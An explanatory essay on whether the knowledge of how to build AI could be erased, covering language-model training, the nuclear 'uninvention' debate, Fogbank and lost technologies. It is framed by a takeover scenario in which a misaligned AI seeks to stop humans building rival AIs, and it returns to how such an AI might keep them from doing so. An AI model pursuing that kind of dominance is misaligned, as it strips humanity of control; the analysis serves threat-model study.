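# Can the knowledge of how to build AI be erased?

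## What it takes to build an AI system, and what erasing the knowledge would mean

The knowledge of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the methods, records and practised skill people use to make systems such as chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers have published much of it, and companies keep some of it secret. If it were erased, people would have to discover it again. Whether that could happen is a question about the risks of AI and also about the history of technology, where writers have long argued over whether anyone could uninvent nuclear weapons.

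The question of whether the knowledge of how to build AI can be erased arises from a scenario in which a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, has gained the upper hand over humanity. Humans would still be around, and they could build another AI that might challenge its position. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect such an AI either to permanently end humanity's ability to build competitors or to become so strong that no later AI could threaten it. The first outcome seems difficult to achieve because nobody can make humans forget how to build AI. How difficult it would be depends on what that knowledge consists of and whether ending the ability would require erasing any of it.

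### How a language model is made

The best-known AI systems are built around a language model, a program that continues text. Its makers set up a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections. A training procedure then sets the strength of each connection, so the makers don't write in rules of grammar or arithmetic. These strengths are numbers called weights. A finished model is little more than a file of weights, often billions of them, and a fairly short program that runs them.

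Developers start by collecting text, largely from the internet, then clean it, remove duplicates and filter out what they do not want, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. They also have to know which text helps, and intuition is a poor guide. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) explains how Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, made SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. Scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training material. The team tried making a quarter of the mixture computer code, as earlier research had recommended, but scores on English-language tests fell, so it reduced code to 10%. It found such proportions by trial, in short runs on 50 or 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), before the full run on 11 trillion.

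The next step is to choose the network's design. Most leading models use the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism helps the network pick out the parts of a text that matter most at each point. Few builders start with a new design. Qwen's developers started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Kimi K2's started from that of DeepSeek-V3. Hugging Face explains that a proven design contains years of other people's corrections, while a team that starts from scratch has to rediscover every problem itself. So a builder mostly needs to know which design to copy and which changes are safe. If the record of earlier designs were lost, later builders would have to find and correct those problems again.

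Then the developers train the network to predict the next token, a stage known as pretraining. For each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to every token that might follow, and the training program checks the probability it gave to the token that really does. The measure of error, the loss, is the average over the T positions in the text:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token at t | all tokens before t)

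A probability of 0.5 on the right token adds 0.69 to the sum, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. The program then calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole collection of text.

The procedure fits on a page, and a competent student can program it. Most of what a builder must know at this stage is how to keep it running on many chips for weeks without spoiling the result. Training SmolLM3 took nearly a month on 384 of Nvidia's H100 processors. The usual rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per weight per token, puts the total at about 2 × 10²³ operations. Counts like this measure compute, the processing power that developers use to train or run a system. Within hours of the launch, training speed collapsed, first because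 the storage system could not hold all the data ready, and then because the program that fed in the text was building an index that grew with the length of the run. After a trillion tokens, the team found a worse fault. The new model was doing less well than their previous one had at the same point, even though the previous one had little more than half as many weights. The cause was that chips holding different parts of the network had started from the same random numbers, when each needed its own. The repair took a few lines of code. The team noticed the fault because it had kept the earlier model's results and knew how good the new one should have been by then.

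A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further. Many first add a middle phase of training on more specialised material such as code and mathematics, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as longer than the final tuning and shorter than pretraining. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human judgements, or from an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want. They need to know what to reward and how to tell real improvement from a better test score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,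 post-training needs less compute than pretraining but a great deal of labour, though artificially generated training data is reducing the labour needed. Finally, engineers connect the model to filters, search and other software to make a product.

### Knowledge and capacity

The knowledge of how to build an AI system is separate from the finished model, the hardware and the organisation. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model, copy it and train it further without being able to make one from scratch. Developers who publish weights cannot take them back. A team that lost its weights but kept its know-how could train a replacement if it still had the chips, electricity and text, along with people who could divide the work among themselves and somebody to pay for it. Dozens of contributors spent a year on BLOOM, an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3 that Hugging Face helped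 to organise.

Building an AI system takes knowledge, hardware, energy, data and organisation together. If any one is missing, people cannot build the system: without chips, even perfect instructions cannot train a model. An adversary who wanted to stop people from building AI would therefore have to remove one of these and keep it unavailable. Erasing the knowledge would mean reaching every written copy, because a single surviving copy gives a reader somewhere to start. The argument that nobody can make humans forget applies only to erasing the knowledge.

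Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and others can use without meeting them, such as the loss formula above or a published list of training settings. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people gain through practice or personal contact and that writing does not fully capture. During the preparations for SmolLM3, for example, the loss curve became noisier after the engineers replaced the program that fed in the text, though nothing had crashed. They remembered a similar pattern from a few years before, caused by a bug in how a program shuffled its documents, and shuffling turned out to be the problem again.

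Some of the knowledge that papers leave out can be written down, so it isn't tacit in this sense. Lewis Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in the lecture abstract *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. The playbook records many of these decisions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, use the word more loosely and arrive at something useful for the question of erasure. They consider all the decisions a programmer must make to rebuild the software behind a machine learning paper. Tacit knowledge, for them, is the set of decisions that the paper alone leaves open but that the programmer could settle with more to go on. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, they sort these by difficulty:

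- Relational knowledge becomes clear from the papers that the target paper cites and from their code.
- Somatic knowledge, which practitioners hold as experience and intuition, becomes clear only when someone runs the program and watches what goes wrong.
- Collective knowledge consists of a research community's shared habits, and a newcomer has to infer it from many of the community's programs at once.

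On this account, how much a reader can learn from a paper depends on what else has survived. A paper that is usable today could become hard to understand if its accompanying code disappeared, even if the paper itself were intact.

### Erasure, uninvention, relinquishment and suppression

A technology can go out of use in several ways, and people often call all of them "losing" it. Instant photographic film, which develops into a finished picture within minutes, is a useful example for telling them apart.

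Relinquishment means choosing not to use a technology that one still knows how to make. Polaroid, which had sold instant film since 1948, announced in February 2008 that it would stop making it. Digital cameras had taken over most of the film's uses, but Polaroid's staff still knew how to make it.

Knowledge is suppressed when it still exists but others prevent people from using or spreading it. For example, Kodak introduced its own instant film in 1976, and Polaroid sued. A court found that Kodak had infringed several of Polaroid's patents and ordered it to stop, and Kodak gave up the product in January 1986. Its engineers knew as much about instant film after the ruling as before, and anyone could read the patents.

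Uninvention is the loss of a society's ability to make a thing, even if some written knowledge of it survives. Instant film came fairly close to being uninvented. In October 2008 a small company founded by enthusiasts bought Polaroid's remaining machinery for $3.1 million and leased part of a Polaroid plant in the Netherlands. It still had to develop new film, which went on sale in 2010. It could not bring back some old formats, including 4 × 5 inch sheets, because the machines for them had been lost with the factories. If the remaining machines had also been lost and the experienced staff had scattered, the world might have been unable to make instant film for at least some years, even with many patents describing it.

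Knowledge is erased when it is lost from every place it is stored, so that people would have to discover it again. Nothing like this has happened to instant film. It would require the loss of the patents, the factory manuals, the relevant pages of chemistry books, the memories of everyone who had worked on the film, and all the unused packs, which a patient chemist could take apart.

For AI, relinquishment would be a pause that all developers chose to observe, and suppression would be police seizing the chips of anyone who trained a large model. Both would leave the knowledge intact, so building could resume once the choice or the policing lapsed. Uninvention would last longer, because people would first have to restore the missing skills or machines. An AI that wanted to prevent humans from building rivals might not need to erase the knowledge if it could make one of the weaker conditions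 last.

### Three levels of know-how

"Knowing how to build AI" covers tasks of very different size, the smallest of which is training a small model. Hugging Face has released models with as few as 135 million weights, and its *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner*, a page that collects this work, also offers the training text for download. By a rough calculation, training a model of that size on 20 tokens per weight needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, a hundred-thousandth of what SmolLM3 took. One processor of the same type, at the same efficiency, would finish in two or three hours. The model would write fluent sentences and get many facts wrong, but the person who made it would have gone through the central steps of training one.

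The middle level is reproducing a model of a few years ago, and the written record for this is now remarkably full. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which documents a family of open models from Switzerland, comes with the code, the training data and the intermediate versions of the models, so outsiders can retrace every stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release for a model with 16 billion weights, including the training settings and data mixtures. A complete recipe does not show that outsiders could follow it unaided, but Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could probably now pretrain a model like Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. That estimate comes from people who have trained many models. It leaves out most of the work after pretraining and assumes that existing software and datasets are available.

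The highest level is building a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and describes pretraining runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It also finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers make most advanced models, partly because companies guard trade secrets. So far fewer people have the know-how at this level, and less of it is published.

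Whether the knowledge could be erased may therefore depend on the level. What a handful of companies know, and have only partly written down, could conceivably be lost with those companies. It is much harder to see how the method for training a small model could be lost. The levels also shift over time. GPT-3 was a frontier model when it appeared in 2020. The people who started BLOOM did so because they feared that the knowledge would stay within a few industrial laboratories, and by 2022 they had published a model the same size as GPT-3.

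## The argument that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented

The claim that nobody can make humans forget how to build AI has an older counterpart in the debate about nuclear disarmament. For decades people have answered calls to abolish nuclear weapons by remarking that nobody can uninvent them. The remark is short, but it stands for an argument with several steps:

1. Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons is widespread.
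2. Nobody can destroy knowledge that is so widespread.
3. Whoever has the knowledge can build the weapons again.
4. So the abolition of nuclear weapons can never be final.

The knowledge is clearly widespread. The US government published a fairly detailed history of its wartime bomb project, the Smyth Report, in 1945. In 1979 it sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it failed, and the case drew a great deal of attention to the article. By the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book covered the subject. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe this history in a 1995 paper, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). They reject the argument's conclusion, but they agree that much of the explicit knowledge is now irrevocably public and that such knowledge does not disappear short of a social catastrophe.

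The argument's weak point is the claim that whoever has the knowledge can rebuild the weapons, because much of what a country needs to build them isn't knowledge. Dennis's incomplete list of requirements, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, includes enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, a place to test and institutions that can run a large construction project.

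The conclusion also depends on how long rebuilding would take. Abolition would not be final either way, but that would matter much less if rebuilding took twenty years than if it took a month.

### Schell, Schelling and the ability to rebuild

People who agree that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented have drawn opposite conclusions. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a group of prominent American defence scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo. On that view, the world has to learn to live with the weapons. Jonathan Schell, a staff writer at *The New Yorker*, also accepted that the knowledge would always exist, but he based a plan for abolishing the weapons on that premise.

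Schell had described the effects of a nuclear war in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). According to the historian Martin Sherwin, in Library of America's *Martin J. Sherwin*, readers complained that the book offered no plan for abolishing nuclear weapons, and Schell wrote *The Abolition* (1984) in response. McFarlane (1984), in a review also titled *The Abolition*, traces the central idea of Schell's second book to the first. While warheads are on their launchers, the world is a moment away from annihilation. Removing the warheads would add the time it takes to put them back. Dismantling the weapons would add the time it takes to build new ones, which could be months or even years, even though people would still know how to build them.

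In *The Abolition*, Schell presented the same interval as a reassurance to governments. A country that gave up its weapons could rebuild them in that time if the agreement broke down, and knowing this would deter its rivals from cheating. John Clarke, a reader defending the book in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, reported Schell's hope that countries able to rearm in about a month could still deter one another. According to The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism*, the proposal began with a freeze on arsenals, followed by an abolition agreement and then defensive systems.

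Clarke was answering Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser on defence to the British government. In a hostile review for The New York Review of Books, Zuckerman had reduced Schell's message to "agree to agree". When Clarke pressed him on deterrence without weapons, Zuckerman replied that no nuclear power was prepared to disarm, partly because a country that had got rid of everything could not possibly rearm in about a month. If rebuilding is slow and uncertain, that weakens both Schell's scheme and the argument that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented, which assumes that knowledge is enough to rebuild them.

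Schell kept the premise for the rest of his career. In *Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation, he described the bomb as resting on scientific knowledge that nobody can confine, and he therefore worried about a world in which a few countries kept their arsenals while the technology spread to others. In a later essay, *The Power of Abolition*, he wrote that nations' latent capacity to make the weapons "can never be entirely erased". He therefore wanted further steps "below zero" after the last weapon was gone, and finally a legal ban. He admitted that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, the others could do nothing to stop it except rearm.

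By then abolition had some unexpected supporters, including the former US secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz. Sherwin thinks Schell's ideas influenced their appeal. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had helped develop the theory of deterrence, was not persuaded. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he complained that almost nobody had asked why such a world would be safer than one with some nuclear weapons.

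Schelling began by asking what it means to "have" the bomb. In 1976 he had compared this to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It doesn't really, he said, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. He thought a useful answer about nuclear weapons would be a schedule of how many a government could produce and how soon. The United States had needed about five years to make its first two. India, which had already made some, might need a few weeks or less, depending on how ready it kept its people and supplies. Schelling concluded that a world without nuclear weapons is impossible if it means a world without the potential to produce them.

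Schelling then considered what would happen if a major war broke out, or seemed about to. Every responsible government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding, so it would rush to rebuild too. The country that finished first might attack its rivals' laboratories and stocks of material, or threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors in. In peacetime, a dozen or so countries would stand ready to rearm at short notice, with targets already chosen. He called this "a nervous world" and preferred the existing one, in which nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than 63 years.

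Schell and Schelling agree that former nuclear powers could rebuild, but disagree about whether a small lead in rebuilding would be worth having. Schell expected each side to see that a race would benefit nobody, while Schelling thought that the first few weapons would allow their owner to coerce everyone else. Schelling's argument is stronger if rebuilding takes weeks and some countries are faster than others. Both mostly assumed that rebuilding would be quick. If it takes many years, neither the deterrence that Schell counted on nor the race that Schelling feared would work as they described.

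### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, tested how far an outsider could get using public knowledge. Four countries had exploded nuclear devices by the spring of 1964, and the laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for the next one, the "Nth country". It hired three physicists with recent doctorates, D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden. According to the Nuclear Museum, they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. Nautilus reports in *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* that the laboratory chose them because they were ignorant of the subject.

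The three men had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a militarily significant yield, and they could read only unclassified literature. According to declassified Lawrence Radiation Laboratory papers, support groups at the laboratory could carry out experiments for them, but only with information and techniques from the open literature. American law treats most information about nuclear explosives as secret, even when somebody works it out independently, so the men needed security clearances and worked inside the laboratory's fence. Some colleagues there knew the answers and could have revealed with a raised eyebrow whether the men were on the right track, so the laboratory isolated the three from the rest of the staff.

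The physicists started in May 1964 and finished their design about two years and seven months later, on 14 December 1966, according to the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory's summary report. The laboratory concluded that a government with nuclear ambitions and limited resources could develop a credible weapon, as the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, reported when it published more of the records. The physicists later learned that their device, if built and tested, would have been about as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, according to interviews with participants that the Archive summarised in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003). Officials have withheld the list of what the men read and the specific conclusions about how practicable the design was, so outsiders cannot check the laboratory's conclusion.

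The experiment is good evidence that closing the weapons laboratories would not remove the design knowledge from the world. Three beginners recovered a great deal of it from libraries in less than three years, and much more is public now. But the experiment is only weak evidence that they could have made a weapon. The blog post *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012) points out that the men did not build a bomb, and that designing one on paper is trivial compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them safely. The laboratory's summary also listed manufacturing the nuclear material as a major problem separate from design.

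The three men also did not have to learn to carry out experiments, since the support groups could do that for them. And it took experienced weapons designers to judge whether the result was credible. A country with only the library would have needed another way to find out whether its design was any good.

### Tacit knowledge

The distinction between what people can write down and what they can do owes much to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but cannot explain how they do it.

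In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) Polanyi used the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, which brings the bicycle upright. For a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going half as fast has to turn four times as sharply. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and someone who had only read it would still fall off. Polanyi also believed that a craft dies out if nobody practises it for a generation. He gave the example of scientists who had used microscopes and chemistry to try to reproduce the violins that Stradivari once made routinely.

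In a study published in 1974, Harry Collins, whose categories of tacit knowledge appeared above, followed British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new type that a Canadian laboratory had announced in 1970. The builders were expert physicists and had published descriptions to work from, but none of them got a laser working from those descriptions alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with someone who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or a move of staff. Contact with a person who knew the literature but had never built a working laser did not help. Part of the difficulty was that even successful builders did not know everything that mattered. A detail as small as the length of a wire could stop the laser from working, and a builder who had happened to get it right might never think to mention it.

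Collins's study shows why a written record can be less useful than it looks, but not that tacit knowledge is irreplaceable. The Canadian inventors had nobody to visit, so they found out what worked by trial and error, and another group could in principle do the same. The practical question is how long this would take.

### The case that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi applied this idea to the bomb, reasoning that if making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, a society could lose the ability to make them. Skills decay without practice and die out if no new generation learns them from the old one. After a long enough pause, perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted the weapons back could study documents, drawings and old hardware but would still have to reinvent part of the technology. The two sociologists also made the case in a newspaper in 1995, fifty years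 after Hiroshima (Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*).

Their evidence begins with the wartime project at Los Alamos in New Mexico. When the laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already understood the basic idea of the bomb. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that putting a bomb together would be easy once they had the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the laboratory, thought in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans called for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was engineering that had looked simple in advance. In 1944 the laboratory also had to abandon one of its planned designs because plutonium from reactors behaved differently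 from the small samples it had studied.

MacKenzie and Spinardi then interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, but they did not think these replaced personal judgement. The programs contained approximations and left out some of the physics, so the laboratories had to adjust them against the results of test explosions. Nobody used a new program until it had reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even so, designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. They used the word "judgement" to mean knowing which parts of a program to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter.

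One designer tried to put all this into a classified textbook and gave up. Newcomers with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. They learned by working with older designers, who reviewed everything they proposed. The interviewees estimated that the United States had between fifty and seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

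Production also required this judgement. Components picked up nicks and scratches, and somebody had to decide whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much depended on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but they note that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the importance of judgement. The computing specialists did not deny it either, though they might have liked to claim that their programs were enough. A more serious limitation is that almost all the interviewees had worked on advanced weapons with little margin for error. Simpler weapons tolerate more error, so a new nuclear power may need less skill than the interviews suggest.

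The two sociologists therefore turned to the countries that built weapons later. If documents were enough, these countries should have had a much easier time than the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for each programme:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of an American bomb |
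| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No significant contact with earlier design teams |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some Soviet training and equipment, but no known design |

The Soviet Union came close to testing whether documents are enough to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, supplied a diagram and a detailed description of the American bomb, which the Soviet team set out to copy. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, had to justify asking for 70 people, and he eventually needed many times that number. He later recalled that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. Fuchs's information mainly gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

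Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos. They had left their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American effort. In 1944 planners expected the whole atomic research establishment to employ fewer than 400 people. By the beginning of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons, and Britain had changed the design it meant to copy. Pakistan reportedly received a complete, tested design from China and still took several years to master part of it.

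These histories fit the idea of tacit knowledge but don't prove it. Most of the cost and much of the staff went into producing the nuclear material, which would have taken years even for people who knew exactly what to do. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that nobody can say how long design alone would have taken. They also mention that, as far as anyone knew in 1995, every foreign programme's first test had worked. This counts against their case, because one would expect more failures if the skill were very hard to acquire without a teacher. The hydrogen bomb supports their case even less, since three of the four countries that built one after the United States did made the step from the atomic bomb faster than the Americans had.

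Iraq's efforts tested whether a later programme could overcome the problem with money. Its programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of funding and a large trained workforce, and it searched the literature thoroughly. It bought specialised equipment from companies in several Western countries, along with computer programs relevant to weapons. By 1991 it still had no weapon. Inspectors blamed a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor that may have been meant to supply its plutonium.

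MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons why even a long pause might not force people to start again from nothing. Everyone now knows that the weapons work, so a team that ran into trouble would not conclude that the task was impossible. Some of the necessary skill also exists outside weapons programmes, above all in civilian nuclear power. And there might be a simpler route to a crude weapon than any national programme has taken. They therefore think uninvention would require control of nuclear materials and a change in what governments see as their interests, as well as the loss of skill. Losing the skill would slow rearmament and give others a better chance of noticing it.

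They also thought that the nuclear powers might lose some of the skill by accident. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing for about three years from 1958. Older designers remembered that the laboratories came to trust their computer calculations more as the pause went on, especially after some senior staff left. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated the effect of ageing on many of their weapons. With testing ended for good, fewer and fewer designers would have seen a weapon through to a full test, but designers would still have to judge whether the old weapons worked.

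### Fogbank and biological weapons

A few years later the United States found that it could no longer make one of its warhead materials. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material that a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced until 1989. Around 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles, and needed more Fogbank. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant and worked from the remaining records. The first results were not good enough, and the refurbishment fell about a year behind schedule.

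Los Alamos later published an explanation. One of the ingredients had originally contained an essential impurity, which the modern process removed more thoroughly. The original workers had not known the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or taught it to their successors. Once the engineers understood the problem, they put the impurity back and could produce Fogbank again.

The Fogbank case gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument some support. A rich government with a continuous nuclear programme unintentionally lost the ability to make a component within about a decade of closing the plant. But it recovered the technique in less than ten years, because it had some of the records, old warheads that contained the material, modern instruments and the money to keep trying. A country that had disarmed two generations earlier would have fewer of these advantages. Fogbank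 was also only one material among the thousands of parts in a warhead, and the people who made the others were still at work, so the uninvention was partial as well as temporary.

Research on biological weapons also suggests that written instructions are not enough. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley used interviews with former weapons scientists to compare state and terrorist programmes. In the 1980s the Soviet Union, which had the largest programme, tried to move production of one agent to a new site. The new staff had the written procedures, but they also needed experienced people from the old site and several years of adjustment before production worked. Strict secrecy was another obstacle, because it kept specialists apart and prevented them from learning from each other. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel studied a published laboratory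 experiment and similarly found that some steps depended on practised skill that even trained scientists found hard to learn from the article.

These studies are about people trying to acquire a skill, so they provide little evidence about whether a society can lose one. Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel argue convincingly that governments overestimate the danger from published recipes. But the Soviet Union did eventually succeed, because it had the people and the time. Lack of tacit knowledge is a much greater obstacle for a small group in a hurry than for a large state that can work for a decade.

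### Weapons that nobody wants

Ward Wilson, an American critic of nuclear weapons, gives a different reply in *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013). He agrees that nobody can uninvent them but thinks this is beside the point. Technologies disappear, he argues, when they are no longer useful or something better comes along, and people rarely forget how they worked. For Wilson, the question is therefore whether nuclear weapons are useful, and he thinks they are much less useful than governments believe.

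Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* makes a similar point with plans that were never carried out. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, wanted to use such bombs to melt Arctic ice and dig seaports. Other physicists spent years on Project Orion, a rocket that would have been propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. Anyone can still read about both ideas. Nobody had to suppress them, because they were not useful enough to pursue.

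In the terms used earlier, this is relinquishment, the most common way for a technology to go out of use. It rebuts the claim that abolition would require forgetting how to build the weapons. But a weapon's usefulness depends on what others have. Schelling argued that a country with a few nuclear weapons would gain most when its rivals had none, so the weapons might become more attractive as they became rarer. Wilson could reply that threats to use them would still achieve little, but that is a separate dispute about military history, and most nuclear powers disagree with him. Relinquishment also offers little to an AI that wants no rivals. People build AI because they find it useful, and those who had lost control to one AI would have a new reason to build another.

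### The versions that survive

None of the critics disputes the claim that nobody can erase the explicit knowledge of nuclear weapons. Even the loss of Fogbank was only a partial uninvention, since engineers still had written records and samples to work from. For AI, the corresponding claim would be that nobody can erase the published methods.

The claim that whoever has the knowledge can rebuild is true of the kind of country Schelling had in mind, one that disarmed recently and kept its experienced staff and nuclear material. It becomes less true each year that nobody practises. *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back*, from Foreign Policy In Focus, discusses a paper in which Christopher Ford, a former American diplomat, used this point to argue against Schell. Ford warned that a former nuclear power might find it very hard to relearn weapons design after a long absence. If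 so, governments could not rely on rearmament as a deterrent for very long unless they kept teams of designers in practice, which would prevent the loss of skill that might otherwise make abolition more durable.

How fast the ability fades depends on how hard it is to practise. Nuclear designers learned from test explosions, which are expensive and highly visible, and from work with materials that governments control. Practising training a small language model takes only one suitable processor and a few hours. Tacit knowledge of how to build AI may therefore be harder to lose, at least for small models.

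The conclusion that abolition can never be final also holds, but in a weaker form than people usually give it. Los Alamos started with less information than any later team and, with enormous resources, still needed only about two years to build a bomb. A determined state could do it again, however much skill had disappeared, and it would know from the start that a bomb was possible. So no act of disarmament can guarantee that nuclear weapons will never return, but it can make their return slow, expensive and easy to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats irreversibility as a matter of degree, which governments can increase by taking apart the whole system behind the weapons: its materials and institutions, the skills of its staff and the meaning that people attach to the weapons. Somebody would still have to watch for attempts to rebuild that system, and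 an AI that had stopped humans from building rivals but left the knowledge in place would likewise have to watch for new attempts.

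## How technologies have been lost

Engineers eventually made Fogbank again, so it is a weak precedent for erasure. A technology that vanished everywhere would be a stronger one. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, claimed in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010) that no technology has ever gone extinct worldwide. He repeated the claim on the radio, where the science journalist Robert Krulwich refused to believe him.

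### Kelly's claim and Krulwich's challenge

Krulwich said he needed half an hour to find a tool that nobody made any more. According to NPR's *Tools Never Die. Waddaya Mean, Never?* (2011), he tried carbon paper, parts for steam-powered cars, Paleolithic hammers and six pages of farm tools from a mail-order catalogue of 1895. Somebody was still making every one of them. He then appealed to listeners and chose three of their suggestions:

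- the corvus, a spiked bridge that Roman crews dropped onto enemy ships
- ferrite memory cores, which held data in early computers and jukeboxes
- radium suppositories

Kelly replied in *Technologies Don't Go Extinct* by pointing to gangplanks, ferrite cores used outside computing, and modern devices for treating the rectum with radiation. Krulwich conceded, though Kelly admits that whether these are the same technologies may be "a game of semantics".

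The outcome of the bet depends on how narrowly a technology is defined. If a gangplank counts as a kind of corvus, hardly anything can go extinct, because most tools resemble something still in use. The corvus probably is extinct if it must have its spike, but any shipyard could quickly build one. Kelly's test is whether anyone still makes a thing, not whether anyone knows how. It also ignores periods when nobody made the thing. Archaeologists had to work out many ways of shaping stone by experiment, so some of the stone hammers that counted against Krulwich may come from a revived craft.

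An erased technology would be one that people could once make and later could not, with no surviving record or practitioner good enough to restore it. Such cases are hard to find partly because people can name only technologies they have heard of. Until divers recovered the Antikythera mechanism from a shipwreck in 1901, historians did not know that ancient Greek craftsmen could build such elaborate geared calculators. Other lost devices may have left no trace. The known cases are mostly local losses, many of them in small communities.

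### Small and isolated populations

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea covered the land bridge, and the Tasmanians lived without outside contact until Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century. By that time they used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians had lost some of their skills because they were isolated.

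Excavations at Rocky Cape, in Tasmania, give Henrich some support. Archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago, as do fish bones across the island at about the same time, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met refused to eat fish. Henrich suspects that warm clothing disappeared too, because people had probably used some of the bone tools to make it. But he acknowledges that the Tasmanians may never have had many of the missing tools. Everett Bassett, who reinterpreted the fish bones, thinks they may have come from the stomachs of seals.

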